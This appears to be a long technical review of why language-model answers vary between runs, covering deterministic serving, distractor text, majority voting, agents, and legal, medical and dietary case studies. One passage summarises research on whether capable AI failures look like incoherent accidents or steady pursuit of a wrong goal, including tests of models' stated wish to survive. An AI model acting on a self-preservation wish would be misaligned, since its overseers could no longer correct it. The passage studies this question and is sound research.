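- For matrix multiplication, the software uses one fixed procedure for every batch size. This costs about 20% of the speed of the standard version.
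- For attention, it splits the text into pieces of a fixed size. The usual method might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when four cores are free, and into a different number of pieces when the server is busier. The batch-invariant method always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

In a test with 1,000 requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention program took 42 seconds, about 60% longer than ordinary vLLM.

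LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another widely used serving program, based on the same batch-invariant operations. Joshi and colleagues mention deterministic versions of both vLLM and SGLang, which have less overhead than before but are still noticeably slower than ordinary serving. Mandl and colleagues list two newer methods, LLM-42 and CoRun, which use verification and padding to deal with the effects of batching. But they still describe ordinary serving as variable in October 2026, so a user can't assume that a service runs in a deterministic mode.

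These modes don't guarantee the same answer on different hardware. Thinking Machines Lab notes that another GPU or software version may give a different result, though it should then give that same result every time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this problem.

Some uses justify the slower speed of deterministic inference. A developer looking for a bug needs to reproduce the faulty answer. Determinism can also help in reinforcement learning, where the program that writes solutions and the one that updates the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this difference. Training went smoothly when both programs computed exactly the same probabilities, but it also went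 smoothly with a standard statistical correction.

### Repeatable and wrong

Joshi and colleagues argue against making determinism the default, because a single fixed answer hides how often the model would have given a different one. This is a fair objection to testing a model only with greedy decoding, but batch-invariant serving also works with sampling. A tester can sample 100 answers with 100 different seeds, count how many are wrong, and later reproduce any of them exactly.

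The experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues shows how many repeatable answers are wrong. They called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same option at least nine times out of ten. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general knowledge questions, the percentages were:

| Model | Temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Not consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80 | 18 | 2 |
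| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 78 | 16 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3 | 81 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.0 | 77 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 58 | 22 | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 43 | 7 | 50 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.3 | 41 | 33 | 26 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 1.0 | 24 | 10 | 67 |

Lowering the temperature made the small models more consistent, but about half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's gain in consistency came from wrong answers, as did more than half of DeepSeek LLM 7B's. A low temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, even if that answer is wrong. Consistency was a better sign of a correct answer at a temperature of 1, where 86% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's consistent answers were right, than at 0.3, where 73% were.

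Average accuracy again hides most of this inconsistency. The ten runs of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.3 differed in accuracy by less than a point, although the model gave inconsistent answers to about a fifth of the questions.

In an even clearer case, Atil and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature zero gave the same answer all ten times on 91.1% of the accounting questions, but the right answer all ten times on only 48.9%. On 42.2% of the questions, then, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Anyone who checked an answer by asking again would almost always have seen the same one, but nearly half of those repeated answers were wrong.

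## How irrelevant input adds to variation between runs

GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated its wrong accounting answers when the prompt stayed the same. But many products never send the same prompt twice, because a search may return different passages from one day to the next, or an agent may read the same files in a different order. The runs then differ in their input as well as in sampling and rounding.

### Variance within and between contexts

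Let $Y$ be 1 if a run answers "Yes" and 0 if it answers "No", and let $p_c$ be the probability of "Yes" when the prompt contains context $c$. The law of total variance splits the variation between runs into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_c(p_c)$$

The first part is the average variance among runs that share a context, and the second is the variance of the probability across contexts.

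Suppose the model answers "Yes" 90% of the time in one context and 50% of the time in another, and half the runs get each context. The variances within the two contexts are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which average 0.17. The mean probability of "Yes" is 0.7, and each context is 0.2 away from it, so the variance between contexts is 0.2² = 0.04. The total variance is 0.21, which equals 0.7 × 0.3.

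The probability that two runs disagree is twice the variance. In this example, they disagree 42% of the time if each gets its own context, and 34% of the time if both get the same one. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the search returned identical passages every time.

### More disagreement, or agreement on the wrong answer

Irrelevant text can make runs disagree more often even when it is the same in every run, because it can move a firm probability towards one half. In the earlier example about Berlin, "Computers are useful." lowered the right answer's logit by 1.1. If "Yes" is the right answer and its lead over "No" shrinks by that much, the effect on disagreement depends on the original lead:

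| Lead of "Yes" without the text | Probability of "Yes", without → with (%) | Two runs disagree, without → with (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3 → 98.0 | 1.3 → 3.9 |
| 2 | 88.1 → 71.1 | 21.0 → 41.1 |
| 1 | 73.1 → 47.5 | 39.3 → 49.9 |
| 0 | 50.0 → 25.0 | 50.0 → 37.5 |

The rising entropy that Lee and colleagues measured in NoisyBench fits this pattern, though next-token entropy isn't the same as disagreement between final answers.

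Irrelevant text can also increase disagreement between runs when it differs from one run to the next. If one set of search results gives a 90% chance of "Yes" and another gives 10%, two runs with the same set disagree 18% of the time, but two runs that each get one of the two sets at random disagree 50% of the time. With repeatable greedy decoding, the first part of the variance is zero, so all the disagreement comes from changes in the context.

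In the last row of the table, the runs agree more often with the irrelevant text than without it, because more of them are wrong. If a stronger distractor lowers the chance of a right answer from 60% to 5%, disagreement falls from 48% to 9.5%. If the chance falls from 90% to 10%, disagreement doesn't change, although the fall would count as a change of 80 points in Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's Instability. Repeated runs on a prompt that already contains the distractor therefore can't measure how much harm it does.

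### Reworded prompts at temperature zero

Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, compared exact repeats of a prompt with repeats that used synonyms or slightly different phrasing. The prompts were everyday requests, such as advice for someone starting a vegetable garden, and each combination of model and prompt ran 20 or 30 times. A third condition fed the previous answer back into the next prompt. For each condition, Nicholson divided the number of distinct output texts by the number of runs. At temperature zero, the averages were:

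| Model | Exact repeats | Reworded prompts | Previous answer fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini (through OpenAI's service) | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| llama3.1-8b (on a local GPU) | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Rewording the prompts roughly doubled the share for gpt-4o-mini and tripled it for Llama. Even 20 to 30 identical outputs would score 0.03 to 0.05, so Llama was repeating itself almost exactly before the rewording.

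The share of distinct texts can differ widely from the chance that a second call gives a different answer, though Nicholson treats them as roughly equal. With 30 runs, a share of 0.24 means about seven distinct texts. If 24 runs gave one text and the other six were all different, two runs would disagree 37% of the time. If the seven texts were equally common, two runs would disagree almost 90% of the time.

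The study also measures variation in wording rather than in decisions, and Atil and colleagues' results showed that the two can differ widely. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every text was distinct even when the prompt was repeated exactly, so the study could not detect an effect of rewording. Both models are small and date from 2024. Rewording a prompt is also different from adding irrelevant text, so the results are only indirect evidence about distractors.

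### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is consistent from run to run and how much is random. They split the error on each question into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of single runs around that average. For a yes/no question that a model gets right with probability $p$, the version with squared errors is

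$$1 - p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all the questions:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

For a single yes/no question, this works out to $p(1-p)/(1-p)$, which is just $p$. A model that gets the question right in 90% of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that gets it right in 10% of runs has 0.1, yet two runs disagree 18% of the time in both cases. A high value means that the errors are mostly unrepeatable, however rare they may be. (The main results use a version based on the logarithms of probabilities, but Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with squared errors.)

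The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included GPQA and MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and questions about potential safety concerns, such as a wish to survive. On GPQA and MMLU, each run had its own random set of solved examples in the prompt, so the measured variance includes the effect of changing the examples as well as the effect of sampling. The examples carry no evidence about the answer to the new question. The results don't separate the two effects, but running each set of examples several times would make that possible.

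Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer. Because harder questions usually take longer reasoning, a second comparison split runs on the same question at the median length. The longer runs still had clearly higher error-incoherence, though their accuracy was about the same. SWE-bench showed the same pattern when length was measured by the number of actions.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, on many questions, a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long argument could justify any of them. Longer runs would then produce a wider range of answers, whichever model wrote them. As in Bae and colleagues' comparison by length, a run may also be long because the model was already struggling with the question. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence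 for all except Sonnet 4, so length itself is probably not the cause.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares a model with reasoning on and off, without changing its parameters or the prompt, in 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. It finds that reasoning makes a model's errors concentrate on the same wrong answers. This seems to contradict the finding of growing incoherence, but the two studies make different comparisons, and the budget result helps reconcile them. Turning reasoning on may make errors more repeatable overall, while the runs that happen to be longest still vary the most.

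The results on model size are mixed. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions and rose, though noisily, on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

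The researchers infer from these results that failures of very capable AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the share of error due to variance can't support this inference. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" but would still succeed at nearly everything it attempted, so it could still be dangerous if its goals were harmful. RobertM also argues that a small model's consistent errors come from a lack of ability, so they are poor evidence about which goals a capable model would pursue. The post also points to another model family, Gemma 3, in which error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of five groups of questions.

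In the discussion below the post, members of the research team agreed that they had overstated some implications and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and they revised their blog post. They maintained that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal would show up as bias, and that the relationship with task length is very robust. The narrower finding that a larger share of a model's error varies from run to run on tasks with long reasoning seems solid, but the inference from exam questions to the goals of future systems is much weaker.

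*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that error-incoherence lumps together kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. For example, it would count variation the same way whether a search returned different irrelevant passages each time or the model sampled from nearly tied options. Using a fixed set of passages would help only in the first case.

### Agents that choose what they read

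An agent's context varies even when every run starts from the same prompt, because the result of each action is added to the text for the next step. Rabanser and colleagues tested models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, and found that all 15 models had low consistency of outcomes. Across repeated runs, the agents took similar kinds of actions but in different orders. If an agent opens a long, unhelpful web page early in one run, that page stays in its context for later decisions. In another run, it may find the right page first and never open the unhelpful one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the inconsistency arises this way, because the researchers didn't control what the agents read.

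Small changes in reliability add up over many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 decisions and a single error ruins it:

| Accuracy of each decision (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Two runs have different outcomes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 82 | 30 |
| 97 | 54 | 50 |
| 90 | 12 | 21 |

A distractor that lowers accuracy by 2 points per decision would turn a fairly dependable agent into one that succeeds in about half its runs. With a larger drop, outcomes become more consistent again because the agent nearly always fails. Real agents can recover from some errors, so their success rate probably falls less steeply.

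This also matters when interpreting the consistency scores, because an agent that always fails a task scores as high as one that always succeeds. Smaller models often scored as high as larger ones or higher. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways to solve a task, but smaller models may also score high partly because they fail every time. The scores are also slightly too high because each task was run only five times. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average because of chance.

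Most of the models handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many were sensitive to a reworded instruction. The agents therefore seem to share some of the sensitivity to phrasing that Nicholson measured in short texts.

### Majority voting

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is self-consistency, in which a program samples several runs and returns the most common answer. If each of 15 runs is right with probability $p$ and there are only two options, the vote is right with probability

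$$\sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{15-k}$$

An accuracy of 60% per run becomes about 79% for the vote, but an accuracy of 40% becomes about 21%. If irrelevant text has moved a question from 60% to 40%, a vote over runs that all contain this text makes the result worse. The vote also makes the error look more stable, because two single runs would disagree 48% of the time, while two votes of 15 would disagree only 34% of the time. (With more than two options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer gets more.)

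Voting works when the right answer is still the most likely one. This was evidently usually true in GSM-IC, where voting over 20 solutions let Shi and colleagues recover most of the accuracy lost to the irrelevant sentence.

When the context varies, it matters whether the runs share one. For $n$ runs, the variance of the share of "Yes" answers is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_c[p_c(1-p_c)]}{n} + \mathrm{Var}_c(p_c)$$

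if they all use the same randomly chosen context, and $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$ if each run draws its own. With the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 from before, 15 runs give 0.051 in the first case and 0.014 in the second. More runs can't reduce the 0.04 that comes from the choice of a shared context.

Suppose a search is equally likely to return passages that make the model 90% accurate and passages that make it 30% accurate. A single run is right 60% of the time. If 15 runs share the same search results, their majority vote is almost always right with the good passages but right only 5% of the time with the bad ones, so it is right about 52% of the time overall. If each run does its own independent search, the vote is right 79% of the time. A developer using 15 runs may therefore gain more by varying the retrieved text than by repeating one prompt, provided the right answer is the most common one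 on average across searches.

In an experiment with o4-mini on GPQA, Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from up to 32 runs. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because an action such as sending a payment takes effect each time it is repeated.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that a stable preference for one wrong answer on each question was enough to explain how often repeated runs agree on a wrong answer, in five open models on two benchmarks. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence doesn't seem to help. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, none of seven weighting methods significantly beat a plain majority vote on any combination of eight models and five benchmarks.

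A model's internal vectors may still indicate uncertainty when its repeated answers agree. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to measure a model's uncertainty, gives an example from a very small Qwen model. The model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agree on a wrong result, but its internal vectors resemble those of uncertain cases. This single example can't show how often such a signal would catch a repeated error.

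### Does attention drift make runs disagree?

Attention drift can't by itself make two runs on the same prompt differ. A model computes its attention weights from the text so far, so apart from rounding errors, both runs have the same weights until their outputs differ. Any larger difference in the weights after that is a result of the different outputs. Drift could still contribute to the first difference by bringing the leading answers closer in probability, so that sampling or rounding errors lead to different choices.

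A direct test would measure attention to the relevant words and disagreement between final answers on the same questions. Zhang, Li and Li (2026), in *Route-Induced Density and Stability (RIDE)*, come close to this. They gave three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about 200 items each from mathematics, formatting and common-sense tasks, with and without a short prefix. The prefix was either a label for the type of task, such as "[RouteTag=math]", a wrong or meaningless label, or a sentence such as "You are a Math Expert." For each item, they measured two things:

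- The first was the share of attention in the last layer that went to typical words of the field, such as "equation" or "integer".
- The second was output stability, which they measured by the entropy of the next-token probabilities and by how much several sampled answers differed in meaning.

The correct label and the expert sentence lowered attention to the keywords by about 0.04 to 0.06 in Llama and Qwen and raised it by about 0.016 in Mistral. But these changes in attention predicted changes in stability poorly. Their correlation with entropy was at best weak to moderate in Qwen, and their correlations with differences in meaning were mostly close to zero.

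This is some evidence against a strong link, but the test would probably have missed a moderate one. The word "equation" identifies a mathematics problem, but the answer doesn't depend on it, so a model could ignore the word and still attend to the right numbers. The study set the attention share to zero for items without any keywords, which adds noise, and it examined only the last layer. A correct label is also useful information, unlike a remark about computers.

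In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026), attention became more spread out towards the end of the answer in every model, but uncertainty about the next token fell in some models and rose in others. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also finds that the spread of attention and the spread of the next-token probabilities are related but different quantities. So spread-out attention doesn't necessarily mean that the leading tokens have similar probabilities, and drift would have to make them similar for runs to diverge.

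*Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) masks different selections of attention heads in one layer and measures how much the resulting predictions disagree. Its measure is mutual information, the entropy counterpart of variance between contexts. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the total entropy is 0.88 bits, of which 0.73 is the average within a context and 0.15 is mutual information. The masking shows that a prediction can depend on which heads are active, but ordinary runs on one prompt all use the same heads.

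*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) studies runs that diverge naturally. It samples 20 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, selects the prompts that produce both correct and false answers, and compares the residual streams of the correct and false runs at every layer and step. That design would suit a test of attention drift, but the paper doesn't compare attention weights. According to Liang and colleagues, researchers have mostly judged uncertainty measures by how well they predict correct answers, which is a different question from whether runs agree.

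Irrelevant text can draw attention away from the question and can also shrink the right answer's lead, but these studies don't show that the lost attention makes runs disagree, so that link is an inference. An experiment could test it by keeping the irrelevant text fixed, adding Xiang's attention bonus to the question, and counting how often the final answers of 20 runs still differ.

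## Decisions made on weak evidence

Distractors can make a model's two leading answers almost equally likely, but so can a prompt that contains little evidence for either. A patient's message may be too vague to settle whether she needs a doctor, and a photograph of a meal doesn't show how much oil is in it. Weak input like this should affect the answer a little, whereas irrelevant text shouldn't affect it at all.

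### Near ties and unfounded confidence

Bayes' rule gives the right size for the effect. For two options A and B and a piece of evidence E,

$$\ln\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \ln\frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and a piece of evidence is 1.2 times as likely if A is true as if B is true. A then has a probability of 55%, and a model that reflected the evidence correctly would give A a logit lead of only 0.18 over B. An irrelevant sentence that cut this lead by 0.5 would outweigh the evidence and reduce the probability of A to 42%. With sampling, two runs would disagree about half the time with or without the irrelevant sentence, which is the maximum for two options. Under greedy decoding, the sentence would change the answer from A to B in every run.

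Suppose another model gives A a lead of 4 on the same evidence, or a probability of 98%. Its runs disagree only 4% of the time, and the irrelevant sentence lowers A's probability only to 97%. This model looks more dependable, but on questions with evidence of this strength it would still be right only 55% of the time. So neither agreement between runs nor resistance to irrelevant text shows that the evidence is strong.

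### Legal questions on which judges disagreed

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from US appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 change the names and condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with instructions to make the two sides equally strong. They then asked three models who should win, putting each question to each model 20 times at temperature zero, where some nondeterminism remains. They called a model unstable on a question if it didn't name the same party every time.

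| Model | Unstable questions (%) | Agreement with the court (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4 | 46.4 |

A question counted as unstable if even one run deviated. If a model names the same party 97% of the time, 20 runs will include at least one deviation 46% of the time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the runs agreed almost completely on many of the unstable questions, so the percentages of unstable questions overstate the number of near ties.

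Claude resembles the model with the unfounded lead. It named the same party in all 20 runs on 89.4% of the questions, yet it agreed with the court barely more often than a coin toss would. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that Claude and GPT-4o did slightly better than chance and Gemini worse, with a margin of error of about 1 point. But that margin treats 20 answers to one question as 20 independent results. With 500 questions it should be around 4 points, so none of the three models clearly differs from guessing. (The court's majority may also have been wrong, and o1's summaries left out much of what the judges had read.)

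A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and each model answered yes in some runs and no in others. Someone who reads only one such answer can't tell that another run would produce an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion.

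Different models were also unstable on different questions. The correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18, so the closeness of a case explains little of the instability.

### Distracting sentences in medical questions

Exam questions normally contain enough evidence for one answer, but an irrelevant sentence can still change a model's choice if the model only slightly prefers that answer. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added such a sentence to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o wrote each sentence to include a medical term from a wrong option, either using the term nonliterally or attributing the condition to someone other than the patient.

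One question describes a man with slurred speech and a blood alcohol level of 0.04%. The added sentence mentions that a friend of his aunt carries candy because of her low blood sugar. GPT-4o treated the candy as evidence of hypoglycemia and gave that as its answer.

Accuracy fell by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. The average loss was just under 4% for proprietary models and about 11% for general open ones. Models that did better on the original questions lost less accuracy, which fits the idea that small leads are easier to overturn. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect, although a similar one had helped a little in GSM-IC. As with the clauses in GSM-NoOp, the exam format may partly explain the loss, because exam writers rarely include a detail for no reason. In another answer, GPT-4o called the added sentence a "hint".

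Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made the test harder in *EXCISE*. They generated eight candidate sentences for each wrong option and kept the one that pushed a reference model most strongly toward a wrong answer. Nine open models, including medical and reasoning models, lost 19 to 32 points. These sentences were selected to mislead, so ordinary remarks in a patient's record should do less harm.

Their comparison of two remedies also bears on the earlier experiments with attention heads. They masked a fixed set of heads that entrainment research had linked to distraction, and separately blocked all attention to the added sentence. Then they repeated both tests with sentences that pointed to the right option:

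| Intervention | Sentence points to a wrong option: accuracy (%) | Sentence points to the right option: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 78.5 |
| Masking selected heads | 58.8 | 32.9 |
| Blocking the sentence | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Masking the heads made the models avoid whichever option the sentence pointed to. Blocking the sentence brought accuracy in both cases close to what it was without any added text, but this requires knowing which sentence to block.

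EXCISE, the paper's proposed method, finds the sentence whose removal most reduces the current answer's lead. In an ordinary case that sentence is often the key clinical finding, so EXCISE blocks it only if its internal vectors differ enough from those of the rest of the case. This recovered 16.7 to 22.8 points on the hard questions but lost 1.5 to 2.1 points on clean ones. On another set of clean questions, Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.0 points. The method could have particular trouble with weak evidence, since a detail such as a recent trip abroad may fit poorly with the symptoms and still be the best clue to the diagnosis.

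### The way a patient writes

Deciding whether a tired patient should see a doctor is often less clear-cut than answering an exam question. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied such decisions using 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. They changed each message in nine ways that should not alter the medical facts and had four models reply three times at a temperature of 0.7. A small model then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have a test or something similar.

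To allow for sampling, the researchers subtracted the rate at which advice changed when they resampled replies to the original message. These are some of the remaining changes in advice on managing at home, in points:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Advice changed to managing at home | Managing at home was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
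| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only cases that a clinician had judged. This dangerous kind of error became more common but overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other errors must have become rarer.

The first two rows are the hardest to interpret. Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages in those styles, and the researchers checked samples. But a patient who writes that she "might" be more tired provides weaker evidence than one who is sure, so some change in the advice would be reasonable. Extra spaces and lower case carry no medical information, so the shifts of about 6 points in the rows for those changes are better evidence of a fault. The study doesn't measure how borderline each case was, so it can't show whether the advice changed mainly in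 close cases.

*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) describes GPT-4o as stable across different types of missing information but highly susceptible to an outside opinion stated assertively. Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance fell more when the patient's medical history was missing. An assertive tone is at best weak evidence that an opinion is right, so a large effect suggests that the model gives the tone too much weight.

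### Counting carbohydrates from a photograph

People with diabetes who inject insulin need to know how much carbohydrate a meal contains, and a photograph is weak evidence for that. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times* tested four models on 13 photographs of meals, sending each photograph to each model more than 500 times with the same prompt and the lowest available randomness. For one paella, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ranged from 55 to 484 grams. At one unit of insulin per 10 grams, the doses for those two estimates differ by almost 43 units, which could be fatal.

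A range over 500 runs exaggerates the typical variation because it depends only on the two most extreme answers. The median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 11.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.4% for GPT-5.4 and 2.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

But even the most consistent answers could be wrong. A cheese sandwich contained 40 grams of carbohydrate according to the bread's packaging, and all 510 of Claude's estimates were about 12 grams too low. The models' confidence scores didn't indicate which estimates were accurate either, as their correlation with accuracy was between −0.01 and −0.17. These results come from the author's description of his own preprint, and 13 meals are too few to rank the models reliably.

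A model's estimates for a meal also vary with the photograph. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, photographed 20 meals, each from two angles or with the dishes arranged in two ways, and requested 60 estimates per image. GPT-5.1's estimates varied more than GPT-4o's, mainly because they differed more between two photographs of the same meal. Repeated estimates from a single photograph varied by a similar amount for both models.

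Estimates of energy varied less, relative to their size, than estimates of nutrients such as salt and fiber. Wang and colleagues think this is because salt and fiber are hard to see, so the model relies more on general knowledge. That seems plausible, but rounding also makes small quantities vary more proportionally. A change from 2 to 3 grams of salt is an increase of 50%, while a change from 600 to 650 calories is an increase of about 8%.

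### Stored facts about the user

Chat products can store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. These facts are irrelevant to many questions, and accuracy can't measure their effect when a question has no single right answer. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead measured changes in the model's written reasoning.

They selected 422 questions about careers, ethics, money and similar matters that three annotators agreed did not depend on who was asking. A model then sorted each reasoning step into one of 11 categories of value, such as preventing harm or getting a task done. If the steps fall into categories $v_1, \dots, v_n$ without the stored fact and $u_1, \dots, u_m$ with it, the drift is

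$$\frac{1}{\max(n,m)}\,\min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}\mathbf{1}[v_i \neq u_j]$$

Here $\pi$ is an alignment of the two sequences that keeps their order, and each mismatched pair counts as 1. For example, the reasoning might go from protection to practicality to fairness without the fact, and from protection to feelings to fairness with it. One of the three steps differs, so the drift is 0.33. A step can match several consecutive steps in the other sequence, so repeating a step adds nothing to the drift.

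Reasoning also changes between runs when no text is added, and Fang and colleagues used this drift as the noise floor. Adding meaningless filler, spaces or punctuation raised drift 11.3% above the floor for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.0% for Qwen3-4B, but neither increase was statistically significant. Disclosing a major life event, such as a bereavement, raised it 77.8% and 23.2% above the floor, respectively.

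All ten kinds of personal attribute, including age, occupation and disability, produced significant drift in all four models. On a second measure, which also compares how often each category occurs, the effects were 0.75 to 0.98 standard deviations for Qwen3-4B and Claude, and 0.35 to 0.49 for gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. By the usual convention, in which 0.5 is medium, the effects on the last two models are small to medium, although the paper describes all the effects as medium to large.

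The comparison with filler also can't show that personal facts matter more than other facts. A better control would be a sentence such as "Computers are useful," which has content but reveals nothing about the user. A change in the stated reasons doesn't always change the advice, since the final answers often remained plausible.

Fang and colleagues then trained three small models to drift less, using two methods. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded reasoning close to a reference sequence. DPO trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. In the best version of each model, drift fell from 0.242 to 0.204 for Qwen3-4B, from 0.249 to 0.215 for Phi-4-mini and from 0.309 to 0.186 for Gemma2-2B.

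These totals include the noise floor, so part of the reduction may come from more uniform reasoning in general. For Qwen3-4B, rewarding low drift alone hardly helped (0.239), but adding a reward for correct formatting lowered drift to 0.229. GRPO reduced Phi-4-mini's drift more than DPO did, but human raters found that the model's answers avoided distraction 15.4 points less often than before. DPO improved this rating for all three models, although it made Qwen3-4B worse at following instructions.

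### When a personal attribute matters

A personal attribute is relevant if a well-informed adviser would give different advice to two people who differ only in that attribute. Age matters to a question about retirement savings, and a disability matters to a question about changes to a workplace, but neither should affect advice on how to split a restaurant bill. Because relevance depends on the question, Fang and colleagues had people check each combination of question and attribute, which removed 13% of the data.

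Relevance can also be a matter of degree. An attribute that is weak evidence of what a person can afford or would prefer may justify a small change in the advice, but not different priorities. In medicine, it can be particularly hard to judge whether an attribute is relevant. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded conditions that affect only one sex, but one of the Reddit questions is about when a person with heart flutters needs medicine to prevent strokes. Doctors have used risk scores for this decision that count female sex as a risk factor, so some of the changes the researchers measured after swapping gender may be correct.

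### Comparison with human noise

People also give inconsistent answers when the evidence is weak. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a research summary from Nanyang Technological University, claims that models are far less inconsistent than people in this way and that they react more sharply to small changes in a situation. The underlying paper supports only the claim about inconsistency.

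*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o and two Claude models in an auction game. The player offers an item for sale in each of 60 rounds and sets a reserve price between 0 and 100, below which the item doesn't sell. If the highest bid reaches the reserve price, that bidder pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is greater. For each model, the researchers set up 40 simulated players with the age, gender and field of study of real participants.

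| Player | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

The models' prices varied much less than people's, and changing the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference. Showing a model a person's first 30 rounds and asking it to imitate that person increased the variation, but not to the human level. Some of this gap is expected because 40 people differ from one another in ways that 40 copies of one model with different profiles do not.

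Changing the number of bidders tests the claim about sharp reactions. In standard auction theory, this number doesn't affect the best reserve price. All the models raised their prices between one bidder and four, and GPT-4o's rose steeply, from about 2 to at least 20. Beyond four bidders, the models' prices levelled off, while people's kept rising to nearly 40 with ten bidders. So people reacted more strongly over most of the range, and going from one bidder to four isn't a small change.

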